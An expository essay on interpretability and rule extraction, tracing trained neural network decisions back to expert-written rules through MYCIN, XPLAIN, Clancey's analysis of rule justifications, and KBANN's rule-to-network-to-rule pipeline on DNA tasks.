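# Tracing Learned Decisions Back to Expert Rules in Safety-Relevant Systems

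## Rules, trained networks and what it means to trace one to the other

Many programs whose mistakes can hurt people began as rules that experts wrote down. Physicians supplied rules for identifying an infection, engineers supplied the logic that keeps two aircraft apart, and companies wrote policies on what a chatbot may help with. Developers later replaced such rules with neural networks, or used the rules to build and train the networks, often because a network that learns from data makes fewer errors. Parts of the experts' rules may survive in the network, but they are not labeled, so a person can't simply look up which parts survived or where they are. Tracing a learned decision back to expert rules means preserving the link between the decision and the rules through training, or rebuilding it afterwards, so that a person can check the network's behavior against what the experts intended.

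In engineering, a *trace* is a recorded link from one product of development to another that justifies it. Aviation standards, for instance, require a trace from code to requirements. For a learned decision, the trace leads to the *source rules*, which are the rules, decision tree or written logic that experts supplied before any training.

### A program made of rules

An if-then rule gives a conclusion to draw when certain conditions hold. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, stored most of its medical knowledge as such rules. Under its RULE009, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round (a coccus), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is Neisseria. The rule has a certainty of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion when both conditions definitely hold.

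*Knowledge engineering* is the process of getting such rules from experts and putting them into a program. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the project, describes how they did this. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, met repeatedly with two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, and quickly built a working prototype that showed them the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. The physicians could follow a chain of rules and criticise it. Because each rule was separate, Shortliffe could change one and soon show them the effect.

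A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules. MYCIN mostly works backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It finds the rules that could settle the goal, then looks for the facts those rules need, which may create further goals. As it works, it records every goal, every rule it tried for that goal, whether the rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this record a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*.

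The tree lets a user question the program. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. The program printed RULE037, separating the conditions it had already established (a gram-negative rod and one further property) from the one still open, the hospital question. A second WHY brought up RULE003, one goal higher, which needed the answer in order to identify the organism. The command HOW showed how the program had established a fact. For one fact it cited RULE027, and for the gram stain it printed "You said so" with the number of the question the user had answered. A user could trace every conclusion to numbered rules and to facts that someone had typed in.

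### A program made of weights

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function that often acts roughly like a switch. *Training* sets the weights. The training program feeds in examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many times.

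d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural-Symbolic Computing* that a developer can choose a network's weights so that it reproduces logical inference exactly. For example, one invented unit can encode RULE009 without the rule's certainty. The unit has two inputs, "gram-negative" and "coccus", each 1 if true and 0 if false. Both weights are 4, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 6. If only one input is true, the sum is 4 and the unit stays off, but if both are true, the sum is 8 and the unit switches on, indicating Neisseria.

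If training shifts the weights to 6.5 and 3, a gram-negative organism passes the threshold whatever its shape. The unit then also reports Neisseria for gram-negative rods, which other MYCIN rules link to quite different bacteria such as E. coli. The rule has lost one of its two conditions, and the network contains no record of the loss.

Anyone can check a single unit by doing the sum. The classifiers that *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain have around 800 million weights, which is small by current standards. A developer can print every weight and every intermediate sum for a given decision, and the record would in a sense be complete, but it would not describe the decision in terms of gram stains and shapes.

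### Three comparisons

*Rule extraction* is any procedure that produces readable rules from a trained network. These *recovered rules* can be compared with the network and with the source rules, and the network can also be compared with the source rules. The altered RULE009 unit shows why each of these three comparisons needs its own name.

*Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the recovered rules give the same output as the network. A developer would recover the rule "if gram-negative, then Neisseria" from the altered unit. That rule matches the unit on all four combinations of the two inputs, so its fidelity is 100%, even though it is medically wrong. Earlier authors often used the word for agreement with the training data instead of with the network, so Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, chose other terms for related properties of rule sets.

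*Conformance* is the degree to which the trained network still does what the source rules require. The altered unit departs from RULE009 on one combination out of four, a gram-negative organism that is not a coccus. How much that matters depends on how common such organisms are among the patients. One can measure conformance without extraction by running the source rules and the network on the same inputs and listing the cases where they differ, but the list doesn't show why they differ.

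Comparing the recovered rules with the source rules shows that training removed the condition on shape. This explains the change in terms the experts can judge, and they may well decide that the network learned something from the data that they had missed. When training is meant to improve on the rules, low conformance is not in itself a fault, so evaluation also requires *accuracy*, the share of cases in which a model gives the correct output.

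The accuracy of such a record depends on fidelity, or how closely the recovered rules match the network. Suppose the recovered rules agree with the network on 95 of 100 yes/no cases and with the source rules on 97. The network and the source rules may then differ on as few as 2 cases (5 minus 3) or as many as 8 (5 plus 3). The record may therefore include some changes that training never made and omit some that it did.

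### Two ways to recover rules

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 81 distinct methods, most of which belong to one of two families.

*Decompositional* extraction uses a network's weights to find the combinations of inputs that switch each unit on. It writes each combination as a rule, then merges the rules of all the units into rules that link the network's inputs to its outputs. A unit with n yes/no inputs can have up to 2^n combinations, about a million for 20 inputs, so practical methods need shortcuts. An influential one came from the gene-recognition work of the 1990s.

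*Pedagogical* extraction treats the network as a black box. It runs inputs through the network, records the outputs, and fits a decision tree or a set of rules to the results. This works on any model, even one whose weights are secret, but the recovered rules depend on which inputs were used.

Some methods combine the two approaches. Gao and colleagues, for example, take readings from inside the classifier and then fit rules to its outputs. Reading the weights can in principle produce rules that match the network perfectly. The full rule list of *NN2Rules* (2022) has 100% fidelity because it is a complete decomposition of the network, but the shortened list, which a person might be able to read, has lower fidelity.

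### What a fidelity figure leaves open

A network makes yes/no decisions on 100 cases and gets 90 right. The rules recovered from it agree with its decisions on 95. How accurate are the rules?

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly and a set of rules gives the same answer as the network on 95 of the 100. If there are only two possible answers, then on the other 5 cases the rules are right exactly when the network is wrong. The rules therefore get 85 cases right if the network was right on all 5, 95 if it was wrong on all 5, and a number in between otherwise. So rules with 95% fidelity to a 90% accurate network can be up to five percentage points less or more accurate than the network.

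Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, give a real example using data on 303 heart patients. Their network was 84.5% accurate, and the decision tree they extracted from it agreed with it on 94.1% of cases. With that level of agreement, the tree's accuracy could have been anywhere from 78.6% to 90.4%, and it was 81.8%. For a yes/no diagnosis, these figures imply that the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 patients, and that the network was right on roughly 13 of them and the tree on roughly 5.

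Inferring fidelity from accuracy is no safer. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the best network was 96.3% accurate and the rules extracted from it were 94% accurate. If both figures refer to the same test cases, the network and the rules could disagree on as few as 2.3% of them, or as many as 9.7% if they had no errors in common.

A close imitation can even predict worse than a plain model fitted without using the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear *surrogate* to it, a readable model that imitates an unreadable one. The scores are R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data 0.78. This is one data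 set and one network, and Craven and Shavlik found the opposite on the heart data, where a standard tree fitted directly to the patient data scored only 71.0%. Together, the two results mean that fidelity to a network is not a reliable guide to how well recovered rules predict.

For safety, the bigger problem is that fidelity weights every case equally. If 20 of 10,000 encounters between aircraft are dangerous, rules that misdescribe the network's behavior in all 20 but match it in the rest still have a fidelity of 99.8%.

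Gao and colleagues measured something close to this. They fitted rules to language-model classifiers on six yes/no tasks, such as spotting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm. Rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and even a single variable reproduced 76.7%, so a very simple rule can reach a respectable figure. On the 281 test cases that the classifiers got wrong, the rules matched the classifier 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. I think a variant of the test is more telling. They kept the same variables but fitted the rules to the correct answers instead of the classifier's decisions, and the rules still matched 63.7% of the errors. Imitating the classifier therefore matched only about seven more of the 281 cases. Somebody will later want a classifier's errors explained, although they are not the same thing as rare hazards.

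Unfamiliar inputs cause a related problem. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 within that range and 0.29 among the poorest tenth. Among the richest tenth, fidelity stayed near 0.65, but the network's predictions had become so much worse that the surrogate's were more accurate. Measuring fidelity only on ordinary cases would not have revealed either change.

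Instead of relying on samples, one could try to prove that a recovered rule holds for every possible input. Wurm shows that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation function. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known procedure can rule out counterexamples in reasonable time for every network. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier. There was at least one earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Wurm writes that he knows of none. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a 1990s method by Sebastian Thrun that passes a rule's constraints through the network layer by layer to check that they are consistent.

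### Who needs the trace

The developer needs to know which conditions training dropped from the experts' rules, which it added, and whether the data justify the changes. Comparing the recovered rules with the source rules serves this purpose. The developer would naturally take the differences back to the experts, much as Shortliffe took MYCIN's behaviour back to Cohen and Axline.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering body IEEE, covers the other parties. It grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that IEEE then adopted.

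A certifier assesses conformance, which means checking whether the network still meets the rules that the authority accepted, under all conditions of use. At the lowest level of the standard, the certifier receives documents on how the designer tested the system. Higher levels may add the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, including the origin of the training data if the system learns. Recovered rules can help the certifier if someone has checked their fidelity on the hazardous cases as well as overall.

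An operator, such as a physician, pilot or driver, wants to know the reason for a particular decision while there is still time to overrule it. Level 3 for users requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 requires one that answers "what would you do if...?". MYCIN's WHY command came close to the level 3 function in the 1970s. Research on rule extraction has mostly tried to describe a network's behaviour as a whole. Of the 81 methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 do this and 3 explain a single decision. Giving reasons also carries a risk, since Winfield and colleagues cite evidence that explanations made people over-confident in a model.

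An accident investigator asks what happened and why. The levels for investigators start with a recording of the scene, followed by a log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs, then the system's high-level decisions, and, at level 4, the reasons for those decisions. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed what had gone wrong but not why, which puts them near the bottom of these levels. MYCIN's history tree already held reasons, but with a network, somebody has to decide what counts as a reason worth logging. If the log holds a recovered rule, the entry is true only if the rule matched the network on that input, and an accident is likely to be an unusual case where the match is weakest. The investigator should therefore also obtain the exact weights and inputs, to rerun the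 network and check.

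## Drug dosing and infection advice: expert programs that lost the reasons for their rules

MYCIN could show a physician which rule had led to a conclusion, but it could not explain why the rule was a good one. William Clancey found this problem while working on MYCIN at Stanford, and William Swartout found it at MIT in a program for dosing a heart drug. Neither program contained a neural network, and anyone could read the rules, but the reasons for them were missing.

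### A dosing program that could only repeat its steps

Digitalis is a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Choosing a dose is difficult because a toxic dose is not much larger than a useful one and some patients are more sensitive than others. Too much digitalis increases the heart's *automaticity*, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. That can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also increases automaticity, so a patient with either condition should get less of the drug.

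The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which MIT researchers developed in the 1970s, made this adjustment. *Capturing clinical expertise. A computer program that considers clinical responses to digitalis* describes how Gorry, Silverman and Pauker studied the way experienced cardiologists gave the drug and captured part of that expertise in a program. The program lowered the dose in advance for sensitive patients, then revised it after the physician reported how the patient responded.

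Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, added a facility that described the program's methods in English by translating its code. For calcium, the translation was roughly this: if the level is above 10, or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously, set the reduction factor to 0.75 and add high calcium to the list of reasons for a reduction. Because the text came straight from the code, the two always agreed. Help text written separately becomes incorrect if someone changes the code without updating the text.

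But when the program asked for the calcium level and the physician typed "why?", it replied only that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. It did not mention automaticity. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) compares this to baking a cake, which a cook can do without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. The programmer had used medical facts to choose the steps, but the program needed only the steps to run. Because the facts were never in the code, translating the code could not reveal them.

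Swartout also wanted to know what users would ask, so in the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him their questions aloud. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated a target level, and the translated code contained the answers. Others were about the meaning of a term. One person asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

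### XPLAIN: recording the reasons while writing the program

Swartout's remedy was a second program that wrote the Advisor and recorded how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes this system, which starts from two bodies of knowledge that a developer has to supply.

The *domain model* contains medical facts about causes and effects. High calcium, low potassium and a raised level of digitalis each cause increased automaticity. Increased automaticity may cause ventricular fibrillation, which the model marks as dangerous. These facts describe the body but don't specify what a physician should do.

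The *domain principles* are general methods with blanks to fill in. One principle, for anticipating toxicity from any drug, not just digitalis, applies when a finding and a raised level of the drug can each cause the same dangerous change. The method is to check for the finding, then lower the dose if it is present and leave the dose unchanged if it isn't.

A program called the Writer begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into more specific goals. When it reaches "anticipate digitalis toxicity", it picks the principle above and searches the domain model for facts that fill its blanks. In the simplified model just described, it finds high calcium and low potassium, and drafts a check for each.

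Some patients have both problems, so the Writer must also combine the two checks. Another principle lets it run them in sequence, so that the second reduction applies to the already reduced dose. This is allowed only if having both problems is worse than having one and neither causes the other. If one did cause the other, the patient would get two reductions for one underlying problem. Each reduction must also multiply the dose by a constant, because repeated subtraction could push the dose below zero. The Writer continues in this way until every goal is a basic operation such as multiplication.

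As it works, the Writer stores the *refinement structure*, a tree with the most abstract goal at the top and the executable steps at the bottom. It also saves the facts that filled the blanks in each principle. Together, these records form a trace in the engineering sense, leading from a line of dosing code to the medical facts that justify it.

When the new Advisor prompts for the patient's calcium level and the physician types "why?", the explanation routine starts at the current step and moves up the tree, skipping any steps the developer has marked as of interest only to programmers. It prints the goal above, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. Then it takes the principle behind the step, fills in the blank with high calcium, and prints that this "also causes increased automaticity". It includes "also" because the physician has already asked "why?" about potassium and seen the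 whole chain up to ventricular fibrillation. It then prints the action, which is to reduce the dose if calcium is high. In Swartout's worked example, the level was 13 against a threshold of 11, and the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

The explanation justifies lowering the dose, but not lowering it by a fifth. The causal links in the domain model carry no numbers, so the developer has to supply any numerical weight XPLAIN needs. A physician therefore can't learn from the explanation why the factor is 0.8 when the old Advisor used 0.75.

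Writing down the reasons exposed a mistake. The old Advisor treated myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, as another sensitivity, with a reduction factor of 0.67. Myxedema did not fit the new principles because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should have handled it in its model of excretion, not as a sensitivity. The old program could print the myxedema step in English, including the factor, but the printout gave a reader no reason to doubt it.

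XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the Advisor, but not all of it. It also couldn't explain the conditions on its own principles. Swartout concedes that at least one of these conditions, whether the effects of two findings are additive, is a medical question that a physician might well ask.

Swartout considered recovering the reasons from a finished program instead, but thought this would be harder. A program that did this would need much the same medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and a given piece of code might fit more than one line of reasoning. Both objections apply at least as strongly to a trained network, where someone would first have to work out what steps the network follows.

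### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey ran into this problem while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He found that he couldn't explain many of the rules to them. One was a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in 1975, soon after he joined the project, about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but still couldn't see why the rule was correct.

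Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the version with a cutoff of 8 years and unfolds it:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds chemically in the growing bones (chelation).
3. The child's permanent teeth discolor.
4. This is an undesirable change in the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The rule includes only the two ends of this chain and omits the steps between them. The chain could also be longer, since each step rests on finer ones, down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept, and few readers need to be told why black teeth are undesirable. The right stopping point therefore depends on the reader. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype based on this idea.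 Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program left out the steps that were too simple or too complex for them.

The missing reasoning matters most when the rule gives the wrong advice. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, stained teeth are the lesser harm, and a physician who knows the rule's purpose can choose to break it. MYCIN had no basis for doing that. Similarly, if a trained network prescribes tetracycline to a seven-year-old, its conformance to the source rule falls, but nobody can tell whether the departure is a mistake or a sensible exception without knowing why the rule exists.

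Asking the experts later does not reliably recover the reasons for their rules. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they normally went through. The intermediate steps are the same for nearly every patient, so an expert has no need to think about them. When the team reorganized MYCIN's rules into a successor, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours of consultation with the rules' original authors to work out what the parts of the rules were for.

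Even when an expert gives a reason for a rule, the reason may be false. Medical students have long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful sign. By 1993 Clancey had given up the idea that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is correct. He preferred to call it a design rationale, a more modest and probably more realistic record, which should cite the previous version's shortcomings in light of how people had used it.

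### Strategy in the order of the conditions

Clancey separates the content of a rule, which is the link between evidence and a conclusion, from its support and strategy. *Support* is the facts that justify the link. *Strategy* is the plan that determines which question to pursue and when. He adds a layer of *structure*, which sorts diseases and findings into families so that a strategy can refer to "unusual causes" without naming bacteria.

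MYCIN's RULE535 shows how these become mixed. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence that the cause is Diplococcus pneumoniae (certainty 0.3) or E. coli (0.2).

Only the last condition is evidence for those bacteria. The rule omits the reason, which is that alcoholics are more likely to draw secretions from the mouth and throat, along with the bacteria in them, into their lungs, and are less able to resist infection. The age condition keeps the program from needlessly asking whether a small child drinks. The first three conditions control the order of the consultation. MYCIN tests conditions in the order they appear and investigates each one that is still unresolved, so it determines whether the patient has meningitis,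 and then whether it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is sensible, but MYCIN stores this plan in the same form as the medical evidence.

Swapping the conditions on age and alcohol would not change the rule's conclusion for any patient, because the order of conditions linked by "and" makes no logical difference. But the program could then ask whether a toddler drinks alcohol before checking the patient's age, and a test that compared only inputs and conclusions would not detect this change.

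Other parts of the order are arbitrary. MYCIN tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which reflects only when somebody entered them. So if a user asks why one question came before another, the reason may be a medical plan or just the order in which the rules were entered, and MYCIN's records don't show which.

According to Clancey, the certainty numbers in rules about causes also generally combine, in a single number, how probable a diagnosis is and how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. An auditor who treated the 0.3 for Diplococcus as a frequency and checked it against hospital records could therefore mistake the experts' deliberate caution for an error.

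### Who needs more than the rule

A trace that stops at the rule is still enough for many purposes. A physician who suspects a typing error can see which answer triggered the rule, and a programmer can find the rule behind a bad recommendation.

A rule recorded without its reasons fails when someone has to decide whether to change it or whether it suits an unusual case. Clancey's example is an outbreak of meningitis caused by the fungus Coccidioides in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients didn't need to travel because freak winds had carried the fungus to them. A program that has only the association between travel and the disease can't work this out, because doing so requires knowing why travel matters.

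Many users may not need the reasons behind a program's rules. MYCIN solved problems well without them, and Clancey thinks its simple, uniform rules may have made it successful because they let the team build and test it quickly. He also argues that a diagnostician who always reasoned from underlying causes would be inefficient. Some rules, such as the one that concludes that a male patient is not pregnant, need little justification.

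The evidence on what clinicians wanted is suggestive but limited. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey in which 146 physicians rated 15 requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. However, 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors, of whom 41% replied. They also rated explaining decisions in general, so the high score doesn't show whether seeing the rule alone would have satisfied them. Swartout's trials give more direct evidence on that question, because a user asked for a justification unprompted, but he did no formal analysis and reported no counts.

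In the one direct comparison, *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practicing auditors evaluated a simulated expert system that offered three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, or an account of its strategy. Justification was the most effective at changing their attitudes toward the system. Ye and Johnson expect the result to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify, which seem to include much of medicine. But they measured acceptance, which would include the over-confidence that explanations can cause.

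## Gene recognition: expert rules turned into a network, trained, and read back out

XPLAIN recorded how it turned medical facts into dosing code, and the record stayed accurate because nobody trained that code afterwards. Training a neural network built from rules changes its weights, so a record of their starting values no longer describes the program. KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin around 1990, was the first system to translate rules into a network, train the network on examples, and extract rules from the result.

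Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on DNA, where a wrong answer might send a biologist to the wrong part of a genome but would not injure anyone. Opitz and Shavlik report in *Connectionist Theory Refinement* that Shavlik and other colleagues also applied KBANN to controlling a chemical plant, and that Towell and others applied it to monitoring patients' heart signals, but the DNA work has the fullest account of all three stages. The DNA work is still the reference design because its source rules, network and recovered rules share one vocabulary, so a person can compare any two of them. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* uses the same three stages to review the work of several research groups.

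### From rules to weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes how to translate expert rules into a network. The network's inputs are the facts that the rules test, and its output is the final conclusion. Each intermediate conclusion becomes a *concept unit*, a unit inside the network named after a condition in a rule.

To turn a rule such as "a if b and c and not d" into a network unit, KBANN gives each required condition a weight of w and each negated condition a weight of −w. It sets the unit's threshold to (P − ½)w, where P is the number of required conditions. The unit adds the weights of the true conditions and subtracts the threshold to get x. Its output is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth version of a switch from 0 to 1.

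Towell and Shavlik found that w = 4 worked well. Here P is 2, so the threshold is 6, and the unit behaves as follows:

- If b and c are true and d is false, the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and the output is 0.88.
- If c is missing, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is 0.12.
- If all three are true, the total is 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is again 0.12.

The same threshold formula works for a rule of any length. The total is w/2 when the rule holds and −w/2 or less when it doesn't. The invented unit for MYCIN's RULE009, with two weights of 4 and a threshold of 6, fits this formula.

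For an OR, where any one condition is enough, the threshold is w/2. Subtracting the threshold leaves w/2 when one condition is true and −w/2 when none is.

When two rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own AND unit and joins the two units with an OR. Suppose conditions 1, 2 and 3 together prove Y, and so do conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven fed directly into Y with equal weights, any threshold low enough for the first rule to activate Y would also let conditions 1, 3, 4 and 7 activate it, although they satisfy neither rule.

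An output of 0.88 falls short of 1, and the gap grows when one rule feeds another. With w = 4, an AND of two conditions at 0.88 outputs 0.74. An AND of two such units outputs only 0.48, which counts as false under a cutoff of 0.5. With w = 8, the outputs stay at about 0.97 or higher at all three levels. Whether the untrained network gives the same answers as a deep rule set, as Towell and Shavlik say it does, therefore depends on w. A developer can check this by running the network and the rules on the same inputs.

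A network that contained only the experts' rules could not learn much that the experts had left out. KBANN therefore adds inputs that an expert thinks may be relevant, and links each unit to every unit in the level below it. The extra links start with weights close to zero, so they have almost no effect until training strengthens them.

Training then adjusts all the weights. The network starts with confident answers, and the standard measure of error barely corrects a confident answer even if it is wrong. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, which corrects confident mistakes more strongly.

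The developer can also mark a rule as a definition. KBANN then connects the rule's unit only to the conditions in the rule and freezes its weights, so the unit still follows the rule after training. This protects only the unit itself, because training can still remove its influence on units further up.

### Two tasks with DNA

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A *promoter* is a short stretch of DNA, just before a gene, where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches. Given 57 letters in a row, the program must decide whether they contain a promoter.

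Michiel Noordewier, who worked with Towell and Shavlik, derived 14 rules for this from the biological literature. The top rule requires "contact" and "conformation". Contact in turn requires a match in two regions, called minus-35 and minus-10, which lie about 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene. Each region has four alternative rules. One of the minus-35 rules requires the letters TTGACA starting at position −36.

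The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The source rules require so many exact matches that they rejected all 106 sequences, including every promoter, and were therefore right on half of them.

After training on 80 sequences, KBANN's network misclassified 7.5% of the sequences held out for testing. FOCL, a program that edits the rules directly, had an error rate of 14.2% with the same number of training examples, and it could use the promoter rules only after someone modified them slightly. Each test set had 26 sequences, so the gap between KBANN and FOCL was fewer than two sequences per test. Two other programs that learn from both rules and examples, EITHER and Labyrinth-k, did at least five percentage points worse than KBANN. KBANN also beat six methods that learn from examples alone and two methods proposed by biologists. One of the biologists' methods was a set of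 hand-refined filters by M. C. O'Neill, whose paper had supplied the promoter rules.

The second task was to find *splice junctions*, the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of the genetic message before making a protein. There are two kinds, one at each end of the stretch, and the program must label a 60-letter sequence as one kind, the other or neither. Noordewier's 23 rules classified 61% of the 3,190 examples correctly, again mostly by labeling them "neither". They found 40% of one kind of junction and 3% of the other.

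On both tasks, the source rules helped most when examples were scarce. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network. About 15 promoter examples brought it within five points of its best result, whereas the ordinary network needed more than 50. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew. With the largest sets, KBANN was still four points ahead on promoters but two points behind on splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules were too sparse to help much, or that they kept the network from finding a better solution that differed from the rules. The second possibility matters for safety, since tying a network closely to the experts' rules may make it less accurate once data are plentiful.

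Towell and Shavlik also deliberately damaged the promoter rules to see how much error KBANN could tolerate. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat the ordinary network even with one spurious condition for every two original ones. Deleting rules did more harm, and KBANN kept its lead only until about 10% of them were gone. Among the changes to conditions inside the rules, reversing them, so that a rule required what it should forbid, did the most damage, and KBANN fell behind once about 30% were reversed. Training can therefore discard an irrelevant condition more easily than it can correct a false one or replace a missing rule.

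### Reading rules out of the weights

The trained promoter network had about 3,000 links. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built a simple decompositional method for comparison, called SUBSET, which searches for sets of inputs sufficient to switch on each unit. There were too many sets to try, so they capped the search, but it still returned about 300 rules per task.

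Many of those rules were near-copies. Suppose unit a switches on whenever at least three of the conditions b, c, d and "not e" hold. SUBSET produces four rules, one for each set of three. The single rule "a if at least 3 of {b, c, d, not e}" means the same and is easier to read. Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions", which includes ordinary AND rules (M equals N) and OR rules (M is 1).

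In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik apply the method's six steps to a unit Z with seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9.

1. **Group similar weights.** The method repeatedly merges the two closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. A, C and F have weights of about 6, and B, D, E and G have weights of about 1.
2. **Average each group.** A, C and F each get a weight of 6.1, and the other four each get 1.1.
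3. **Drop idle groups.** The four light inputs add at most 4.4. With one heavy input, that makes 10.5, which is still below the threshold. Two heavy inputs make 12.2, which is above it without any help. The light inputs never affect the result, so the method removes them.
4. **Refit the thresholds.** The earlier steps can change when a unit switches on, so the method freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds. Here any threshold between 6.1 and 12.2 gives the same rule.
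5. **Write the rule.** Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** Z is true if at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true.

In the third step, arithmetic alone often can't show whether a group matters, so the method runs the training examples through the network and removes any group that isn't needed for any of them. The recovered rules therefore depend on the training data as well as the weights. If a group matters only in a rare situation that the examples don't include, the method drops it from the rules even though it still affects the network's output. This is probably harmless for DNA, but in an aircraft or a hospital the rare situation may be the one an auditor is looking for.

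Averaging weights can also change when a unit switches on. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) describe a unit with a threshold of 10, three weights of about 6, and four lighter weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. Originally, the three strongest of the lighter inputs add up to 10.1, enough to switch the unit on. In the extracted rule, each lighter input counts for 3.2, so three of them reach only 9.6 and the unit stays off. Refitting the threshold may fix a case like this but break another.

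On unseen examples, the rules recovered by MofN made no more errors than the networks they came from. The SUBSET rules did significantly worse than the networks on both tasks. The MofN rules were also more accurate than those of EITHER, which had been tested only on promoters. In *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, Towell (1991) reports the surprising result that the recovered rules were often more accurate than the network.

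The recovered rules did worse than the network on the training examples but at least as well on new ones, probably because the network learns accidental patterns in its training examples and simplifying the weights removes some of them. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce the learning of such patterns, the networks improved, the rules hardly changed, and the remaining differences between the two were not statistically significant.

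A biologist who wants a better theory of promoters can welcome rules that are more accurate than the network, but an auditor has more reason to worry. Such rules must disagree with the network on some inputs, and the error rates alone don't show how often.

For promoters, the method recovered nine rules, compared with the 14 the experts had supplied. The new top rule requires only minus-35 and minus-10. All four conformation rules are gone. EITHER, another method, also dropped them, so the deletion probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of one method. The recovered rules are also less strict about exact matches. One requires at least two of three particular letters near position −10 and excludes certain other letters in the same places.

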